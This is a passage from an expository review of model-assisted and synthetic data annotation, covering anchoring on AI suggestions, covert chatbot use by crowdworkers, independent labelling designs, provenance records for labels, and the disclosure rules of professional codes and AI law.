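Some annotation goes faster with suggestions. *AnnoABSA* (2026) tested a tool for marking opinions about particular features of a product or service. With suggestions, the average time per example fell from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds, though the comparison rests on only eight pairs of measurements. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts extract the details of events from news reports. The experts adopted 60% of the details the AI proposed, and extraction took 25% less time.

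A good suggestion can save reviewers the effort of finding and marking a passage. It saves less when they only have to choose between "offensive" and "not offensive", because the choice takes one click and most of the time goes into reading and thinking. This may be why the suggestions in the vaccination study saved no time. If suggestions do speed up such a judgement, the reviewer may be thinking less about it.

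In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) report that model assistance at Meta reduced handling time and improved data quality across three studies with professional annotators and researchers. They also warn that annotators may rely too heavily on a model's answers, which would deprive the next model of valuable human feedback.

A claim of better quality needs evidence other than higher agreement because, as Beck and colleagues point out, annotators who see the same suggestion will tend to agree whether or not it is right. They also cite earlier work in which people working alone made more random errors, while people correcting a machine's labels made more systematic ones, which do more damage in training data.

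Human review doesn't always improve a model's labels much. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* describes a study in which people edited a model's relevance labels for search results, with no obvious benefit over using the model alone.

Model assistance is easier to justify when the material is distressing, but suggested labels don't reduce annotators' exposure unless annotators see fewer posts or less of each one.

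### Covert use by crowdworkers

Annotators can also consult a model without telling anyone. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise texts. They used keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

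Later figures differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). In the basic version of the survey, with about 50 people on each platform, they suspected model use by under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They counted anyone who seemed to have used a model for at least one written answer, even if only to tidy the grammar.

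On Prolific, Xu and Malkin detected no model use in a version of the survey that asked people to avoid AI. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, which lowered the quality of the data. They also tried the survey with AI agents that operate a web browser. The agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer, but researchers can't count on every agent doing so.

None of these figures has a dependable error rate. Xu and Malkin inferred model use mainly from signs such as pasted text and had no record of who had used a model. They cite studies in which human readers did only slightly better than chance at recognising machine-written text, and others in which automatic detectors were unreliable, particularly on short answers.

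Even a good detector can flag many honest workers. Suppose it flags 90% of the people who use a model and 10% of those who don't. If 100 of 1,000 workers use a model, it flags 90 of them along with 90 honest workers. If 800 use one, it flags 720 of them and only 20 honest workers. A team that rejects work or withholds pay because of a flag therefore needs to know roughly how common model use is on its platform.

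Researchers often rely on weak evidence when judging whether a model wrote a crowdworker's answer. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed answers they believed a model had written. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, and only five of the 44 had used automatic detectors. Twenty-five removed such answers, while six kept some without treating them differently. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to answer parts of the survey itself.

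All these estimates concern written answers, so they don't show how often annotators copy a model's choice of label. A worker who only has to click "offensive" has less to gain from using a chatbot, but also leaves no pasted text as evidence. Records of switching between browser tabs might help detect chatbot use, though people switch tabs for many reasons. Asking annotators for a short written reason would leave more evidence, but it would also give them more work and a stronger temptation to use a model.

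Copied labels also weaken the statistical corrections that depend on human ratings. In the earlier example of forum comments, 200 human ratings brought a model's estimate down from 2.7 to 2.1. If 30% of those ratings were copies of the same model's answers, the human average would typically rise from 2.0 to 2.18 and the corrected estimate to 2.28. Collecting more ratings in the same way would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. Reviewers who openly accept the model's suggestions cause the same problem.

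### Designs that keep judgement independent

The most direct protection is to have people answer before they see the model's label. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI security checks, cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI advice. Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. Contested judgements have no easy check, so a fluent reason for calling a comment harmless may just make the suggestion more persuasive.

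In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgement, and an expert later reviewed the disagreements. This way, the model's output helped catch omissions without influencing the first answers. Velutharambath and colleagues took a similar approach to sorting respondents' comments into themes. Two of them first identified 26 themes by hand, and a language model's list then contributed two more.

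*RITE* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, used the same order to check two kinds of automatic label. Three people judged each of 100 agent runs, and the system locked their answers before revealing the automatic labels and the reasons for them. Participants then agreed with 84% of one kind and 89% of the other. Those percentages measure how often people accept a label they can see, so the locked answers are the better test of whether the labels are right. A project that lets people revise their answers should keep both versions, because only the first is independent of the label.

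Having annotators label before they see the model's suggestions gives up most of the time the suggestions might save. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelling emotions in short texts took about 50% longer without the model's labels, and agreement fell only slightly, so the researchers went back to having them correct the model's output. The small drop could mean that the suggestions had little influence, or that the annotators had learned to label as the model did, since they had already reviewed 40 texts with its labels.

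Sending people only some of the items saves more. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites cost reductions of 50–96% when people relabel only the items on which a model is least confident. Reviewing fewer items also reduces their exposure to distressing material. As in Confidence-Driven Inference, though, people also need to check some of the items on which the model is confident, or they will miss its mistakes there.

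In *Double Triangle Annotation*, reviewers see two conflicting outputs and have to choose between them instead of approving one. This should reduce the influence of any single suggestion, but reviewers may still overlook a third answer. If both outputs contain the same error, reviewers won't see a conflict that alerts them to it.

A team that wants the speed of assistance can have people label a random tenth of the items without seeing the model's suggestions. If unassisted work takes 50% longer, this adds only 5% to the total annotation time. Comparing these labels with other annotators' assisted labels for the same items would show how much the suggestions influence annotators on that task. Unlike the assisted labels, the unassisted ones can also safely serve as the human sample for a statistical correction or as a test set for the model.

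## Published rules and actual practice on using and labelling synthetic annotations

Weights, statistical corrections and fair tests all require knowing which labels came from people, and someone who downloads a dataset can know this only if its makers recorded it. Researchers and professional bodies have begun to publish rules on when synthetic annotations are acceptable and how to mark them, but interviews with AI developers suggest that everyday practice is much looser.

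### From prohibition to free use

The strictest rules concern simulated answers presented as public opinion. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, says the Center interviews only real people and uses simulated respondents for experiments but not for reporting. Her scientific reasons include AI's tendency to stereotype groups and understate disagreement. She accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but holds that asking real people is part of the point of polling. The poll aggregator 50+1 (2026) also excludes "synthetic polls" from its collection.

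A ban like Pew's applies more naturally to simulated ratings than to direct labels, because Pew rejects using a model to replace people's opinions. A model does this when it plays 200 raters and reports what they find offensive, but not when it sorts comments by topic.

Xu and colleagues set a narrower limit in the ethics section of their paper on demographic-aware experts. They recommend using synthetic annotations "sparingly", and "never as substitutes for real, diverse human judgments", for tasks such as rating doctors' communication, where raters may draw on their own experience of race, gender and trust in the health system. They also want synthetic data to be clearly labelled, and weighted according to its trustworthiness to minimise its influence.

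The recommendation allows synthetic annotations alongside human ones. It also fits the paper's experiments, in which synthetic ratings didn't help with doctors' communication. The advice on weights fits less well with the paper's formula, which can make a synthetic rating count more than a human one. A team following the advice could cap the weight of a synthetic rating at 1, the weight of a human rating.

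Other researchers allow synthetic annotation but restrict how people may use the results. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, the dataset of artificial course reviews, advises against using model outputs in high-stakes personnel decisions without human review. It also asks for reports of uncertainty and a way to appeal. *A Durability and Cross-Language Transfer Benchmark for a Validated Teaching-Feedback Classification Protocol* (2026) is stricter. Universities may use its classifiers to help sort student comments that nobody would otherwise read, but must not treat the output as ground truth for personnel decisions.

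If a lecturer's contract were up for renewal, the first rule would let a committee rely on the model's output once someone had reviewed it, though anchoring could make that review a formality. The second would require the committee to form its own view of the comments. Both rules cover a trained model's outputs, not the labels used to train it. The stricter benchmark also doesn't include a check for whether errors fall more heavily on some groups of lecturers.

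Professional codes mostly require disclosure. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) adopted a new code of ethics that defines "participants" and "respondents" as human beings, so simulated people can't count as respondents. Under the proposed duties in AAPOR's *Call for Comments* on the draft, researchers would disclose whether they used AI, what it did and how humans oversaw it. They would also explain how they created any AI-generated sample and report the number of human responses.

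The International Chamber of Commerce and the research association ESOMAR publish a similar code for market researchers. ICC/ESOMAR (2025) reports that more than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognise it. According to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, Article 7 requires researchers to disclose the role of AI and the extent of human oversight, and Article 9 requires them to tell the public if they used synthetic data or AI.

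Disclosure doesn't make a result accurate. A company could truthfully report that a model simulated all its raters and still publish results that are 20 percentage points off, as uncorrected persona ratings from GPT-5.2 were in the test of Perspective-Driven Inference. A code that requires only disclosure leaves readers to judge the accuracy, usually without the human ratings they would need.

None of these documents recommends using synthetic annotations without conditions. The best argument for fewer conditions is that people can't score everything that needs evaluating. One practitioner interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* described an organisation where dozens of teams evaluated models every week, producing far more output than people could score. The researchers warn policymakers that many evaluations may not happen without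 synthetic data. This is a good reason to allow a rough test where the alternative is no test, but it doesn't make the test reliable. Practitioners also disagreed about where the risk lies. Some accepted synthetic data for training, which tolerates noise, but not for evaluation, while others held the opposite view.

### Making "with validation" mean something

A rule that allows model labels "with validation" achieves little unless it specifies the validation. At a minimum, people should label a sample independently, and the team should settle on a prompt before comparing the model's labels with theirs, because choosing the prompt on the same sample would inflate the measured agreement.

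The sample also needs at least 20 to 30 examples of every label, and more for high-stakes uses. If 2% of comments are threats, a random sample needs 1,000 comments to include about 20 threats.

Public datasets are risky for validation because a model may have seen the comments and their published labels during training. High agreement with those labels could then reflect memorisation rather than judgement. Using unpublished comments with new human labels avoids this problem.

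Some models refuse to label offensive material. If a script stores a refusal as "not offensive", the worst comments may get that label. A team should record refusals as missing answers and have people label those comments.

Approval should also be specific to a dataset and a task. *PEARL* (2026), a framework for synthetic student records, approves a dataset for a named educational task only if it passes every applicable privacy and usefulness check. The approval doesn't extend to other datasets produced by the same method. This reasoning also applies to labels, which can be good enough for ranking comments but not for counting them.

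### Marking each annotation

Synthetic annotations need marking at three levels: on each annotation, in the dataset's documentation, and on any result or product that depends on them. In this invented example, a dataset contains four ratings of how offensive a comment is, from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Source type | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Human | Annotator 17 read the comment and saw no suggestion |
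| 2 | Model | A model answered as "a woman aged 50 or over" |
| 3 | Assisted | Annotator 22 saw a model's suggestion of 2 before answering |
| 2 | Imputed | A method predicted annotator 31's rating from her other ratings |

The four ratings average 2.75, but the only independent human rating is 4. Someone who received just the four numbers could not tell which one came from an independent human. The source type therefore belongs in every row, because people copy, merge and filter rows and may lose a note kept elsewhere in the dataset.

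A full record for the model's rating could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Comment 4821, written by a person |
| Annotation | Offensiveness: 2 out of 5 |
| Source type | Model |
| Model and version | Name and exact version, with the settings used |
| Prompt | Prompt 4, stored in full with the dataset |
| Persona | Woman aged 50 or over |
| Date | 14 October 2026 |
| Human check | None for this comment; people rated 300 other comments from the same batch without seeing the model's answers |
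| Permitted uses | Training, at reduced weight. Not for test sets, decisions about this comment or claims about what older women think |

The item's origin and the label's source need separate fields. The model version and date matter because companies change and withdraw models. The prompt field can hold an identifier that points to a separate file, so that the full instructions aren't repeated in every record.

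The record of the human check should include whether the reviewer saw the model's answer first and whether they changed it. Just writing "reviewed" would be too vague for users of the dataset. If a person approved a model's suggestion, the label is assisted, not human. If the person answered before seeing the suggestion, the dataset should keep the human and model answers as separate annotations.

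An imputed rating should be labelled with the method that produced it and the number of the annotator's real ratings that the method used. It should also have a different identifier from the real ratings, so that users don't confuse the two.

The scheme can't detect when a crowdworker secretly copies a chatbot's answer. The annotation will still be labelled "human", so the dataset's documentation should explain what the team did to prevent or detect copying.

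### Does a disclaimer on synthetic text work for labels?

Researchers faced a similar problem with synthetic text before labelling with chatbots became common. Halterman (2023), in *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis*, recommends attaching a disclaimer directly to synthetic text whenever anyone saves it. His sample disclaimer warns readers not to trust the facts in the text, names the text's author and purpose, and gives an email address. He advises researchers to remove the disclaimer only temporarily, as the last step before fitting a model. He also recommends telling annotators that the text is synthetic and marking any published example, for instance with "[SYNTH]".

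Labels, like news stories, should keep their warnings attached, but a label needs a separate field for its source. A disclaimer at the top of a news story doesn't change the story, whereas adding "[SYNTH]" to the label "offensive" creates a new label, which a program may treat as a third category beside "offensive" and "not offensive".

The advice on when to remove the warning should also change. A disclaimer inside a text has to be removed before training because a classifier could learn to recognise it. The source of a label should usually stay available during training, because it is needed to give synthetic labels less weight and to make statistical corrections, but the classifier shouldn't receive it as an input for predicting the label.

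Halterman also describes labels that fit none of the four source types. He had a model write news stories from headlines about political violence. In one version of the experiment, he assumed that every story contained an assault, without having a person or a model read the stories to label them. A dataset that mixes synthetic text with synthetic annotations could mark these labels "assigned by prompt", because they are wrong whenever the model failed to write what it was prompted to write.

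### Documenting the dataset

The documentation should report how many annotations of each source type the dataset contains for each rater group, because users can't tell from an overall percentage how much of one group's data is synthetic. Suppose 500 of a dataset's 10,000 ratings, or 5%, are synthetic. If 300 of those simulate Black raters over 50, and real people from that group gave only 200 ratings, then 60% of the group's ratings are synthetic.

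The documentation should also describe what the team discarded. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*, present NVIDIA's tool for making synthetic data and stress that such data is selected as well as generated. In one project, the tool produced 300,000 candidate database queries and its checks rejected about 68% of them. Selecting labels can remove disagreement. If a team runs a model twice on each comment and keeps only the comments that got the same label both times, the dataset may look consistent because the hardest comments were removed.

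Greco and colleagues aim for an "auditable recipe" rather than exact reproduction, because the models used to create a dataset may change. The recipe includes the prompts, model versions where available, settings, thresholds for accepting an example, and instructions for any model that judged the results. They also recommend keeping rejected examples. The tool can publish a file describing the dataset's design alongside the data, which makes documentation much easier.

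A sample record in the report includes quality scores but doesn't name the model that wrote the answer. If someone copies that record into another dataset without the design file, its origin is lost. This is another reason to keep at least the source type and model in each row.

Automatic repairs to synthetic annotations also need to be recorded. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) had models produce sentences with grammatical annotations. Some annotations described impossible sentence structures, and simple rules changed about 28% of the structural links to make them valid. Researchers who evaluated the repaired annotations without knowing this would overestimate the models. Lago and colleagues recommend treating synthetic labels as approximations, not ground truth, even though they chose tasks on which human annotators mostly agree.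 Their advice applies more strongly to hate speech, where annotators agree less.

### Marking results and products

Readers of a finding rarely open the dataset behind it, so the finding needs its own label. For example, a researcher could write, "We estimate that 22% of comments are offensive, based on 200 human ratings and 10,000 model labels corrected using those ratings." This follows the principle behind AAPOR's proposal to report the number of human responses. Reporting only "10,200 ratings" would be correct but would suggest far more human evidence than there was.

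The position of the disclosure matters too. 50+1 describes the published results of a "poll" by the company Aaru, which had a note at the bottom explaining that the respondents were artificial agents. Anyone who copied the headline figure would probably have left out the note.

Survey figures can spread quickly without such checks. In August, an organisation admitted that it had published fake polls as a "social experiment". According to AAPOR (2026), at least one news outlet, some poll aggregators and a political candidate had shared the numbers as real. Unlike the results of an openly simulated survey, these responses were made up, but the case shows how little checking a figure may get once it looks like a poll. A disclosure is more likely to stay with a number if both are in the same sentence.

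The equivalent for a classifier is a public description of its training and test labels. A buyer needs to know whether "95% accurate" means agreement with people or with another model. Someone whose post is removed needs to know that a model labelled it and how to reach a human reviewer.

### What disclosure law covers

Laws on AI transparency mostly deal with synthetic content or with training data in general, and reach synthetic annotations only in part.

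California's Assembly Bill 2013, which added sections 3110 and 3111 to the state's Civil Code, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. If a dataset has labels, the summary must describe their types. Listing "offensive" and "not offensive" would probably be enough, since the act doesn't require developers to say who or what assigned the labels.

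Developers must also disclose whether they used "synthetic data generation", which the act defines as using seed data to create artificial data that shares some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. Artificial comments modelled on real ones clearly fit this definition. Imputed ratings arguably do too, because they are derived from real ratings. A model's direct label on a real comment fits poorly, since there may be no earlier labels for it to resemble. The act applies only to generative AI, so a company that trains an ordinary hate-speech classifier on synthetic labels would generally not have to disclose anything under it.

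Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's 2025 template for this summary has a section on synthetic data and the models that generated it. Model-generated preference ratings used in training could fall under this section. But providers only have to give an overview by type of data, not the source of individual labels.

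The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these providers. Its November 2024 draft, which *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* quotes, recommended documenting the methods and the names of any models used to generate synthetic training data. The study notes that the draft gave few specifics and didn't cover uses beyond training. The recommendation therefore didn't apply to models used to score safety tests.

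Article 50 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way so that it can be detected as artificial. The article gives little practical help with annotations, even though a one-word label is literally text. It doesn't require a dataset's makers to preserve the mark when they change "offensive" to a 1 in a spreadsheet. Watermarks that rely on a statistical pattern across many words also wouldn't fit into a single word.

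The same article requires disclosure of some AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. If a journalist writes her own story about a simulated survey, the text isn't AI-generated, so the rule doesn't require her to mention that the respondents were simulated by AI.

The AI Act addresses labels most directly in its rules for high-risk systems. Under Annex IV, a system's technical documentation must describe labelling procedures where relevant, which should include the use of a model as annotator. This documentation is for regulators, and the public has no general right to see it. Systems that evaluate workers for promotion or dismissal count as high-risk, but ordinary content moderation does not.

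Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they restrict a post, including information about any automated means used in the decision. Users should therefore learn if a model flagged the post, but the platform doesn't have to tell them whether people or another model labelled that model's training examples.

A dataset can thus comply with all these rules without showing which of its annotations are synthetic. For now, disclosure depends mainly on professional codes and on what journals, buyers and dataset platforms demand.

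### Spot checks in AI development

The interview study describes in detail what developers did in practice. Between May and August 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 people who built generative AI models or products and 10 experts in responsible AI, from 14 organisations across the United States. "Synthetic data" in this study included labels and scores from models as well as synthetic text.

Participants most commonly validated synthetic data by looking at some of it, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One practitioner inspected examples every few weeks. Another, who measured harms, scrolled through a dataset and checked whether it made sense and followed the instructions. Participants acknowledged that different team members might apply different standards.

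Reading examples catches obvious failures. One team asked a model for prompts about various social and cultural identities and found that all the responses were about tacos, because an example that mentioned Mexican food had leaked into every request. But spot checks often miss errors that affect a small group. If 2% of comments are about a minority and the model mislabels 30% of those, only 0.6% of all labels are wrong for this reason. Someone who reads 100 random comments has a 55% chance of seeing none of these errors.

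A few participants went further, asking doctors or trust-and-safety professionals to assess small samples, or training a model on a little synthetic data to see whether it helped. One team counted anything above 90% on the labelling model's own confidence scores as high quality, though the practitioner who described this noted that it was circular.

Documentation was rarely a priority. Some participants thought their code or prompts were documentation enough, and one described several failed attempts to document synthetic data better while working at high speed. A prompt is a useful part of the record, but it doesn't show which model version produced the annotations, which ones the team rejected or whether anyone checked the rest.

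Several participants who used models to score outputs didn't at first regard the scores as synthetic data, or as data at all. A developer who holds this view could in good faith answer "no" to a disclosure form's question about synthetic data, even if a model had assigned every label. Forms should therefore include a direct question about whether a model produced any labels, ratings or scores.

The study can't show how common each practice is. The researchers recruited few participants, through social media, their own contacts and referrals, and most of them worked with text. The interviews took place more than two years ago, and practices may have improved since, but people with the worst habits may have been the least willing to talk about them.

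### Opposite biases in abuse detection

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* reviews how models can help at every stage of moderation: labelling training data, detecting abuse, supporting human reviewers and auditing the system. The review is generally optimistic about synthetic labels but also gives good reasons to record which model produced them.

It cites research in which different kinds of models made opposite errors. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which had learned to follow instructions from collections of tasks, labelled too few texts as abusive. LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which had further training on human preferences, labelled too many. These models are old, but the problem doesn't depend on their age. If a platform switches its labelling model in June, reported abuse may jump in July even if users' behaviour hasn't changed. Recording the model's name and date would help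 people find the cause, but a note that says only "Labelled by AI" wouldn't.

Prompts can have similar effects. The review describes a study in which a model rated the same implicitly abusive sentence as harmful with one prompt and neutral with another. In a study of personalised labels, up to 9% of classifications were reversed when profane messages were paired with user traits that pointed towards a neutral reading. A dataset that records the model but not the prompt or persona would leave such changes unexplained.

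In one study, models asked to explain why a text was toxic often left out the offensive expressions that a classifier needed to learn. The researchers compared the models' explanations with human ones and rewrote the prompts.

The review concludes that human checks remain essential and calls for systematic audits of wrongly flagged and missed content, including differences between demographic groups where relevant. It also proposes using models as auditors. Models can search far more decisions than people can, but an audit still needs some fresh human labels to catch mistakes that the models share. Recording which models labelled, detected and audited the content would show whether the stages were independent.

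### Measuring how often people disclose

An auditor can't work out how often researchers disclose synthetic annotations just by reading papers and dataset descriptions. The auditor can count the disclosed cases but can't count the rest, because an undisclosed model label looks like a human one.

Suppose an auditor examines 100 datasets. Of these, 20 are documented as having model labels, 30 are documented as labelled entirely by people, and 50 come with no information about who or what labelled them. If the 30 descriptions are true and none of the other 50 used a model, the disclosure rate among datasets with model labels is 100%. If all 50 did, it is 20 out of 70, or 29%. To narrow the range, the auditor would have to ask the makers or examine their original files.

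The interview study cites research at Google that found practitioners shifting from "golden" datasets, labelled by humans, to "silver" datasets, labelled by models, and "super-golden" datasets, which experts create and check. Colleagues can use these informal names to judge roughly how far to trust a dataset, but an outsider can't tell from "silver" which model produced the labels or whether anyone reviewed them.

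Tools and publishers could make disclosure routine. AAPOR's task force on AI developed a disclosure tool alongside its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). A dataset platform could require a source type for every annotation column at upload, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. That option would allow old datasets to stay available, and an auditor could at least tell whether a dataset's maker didn't know the source or didn't answer.
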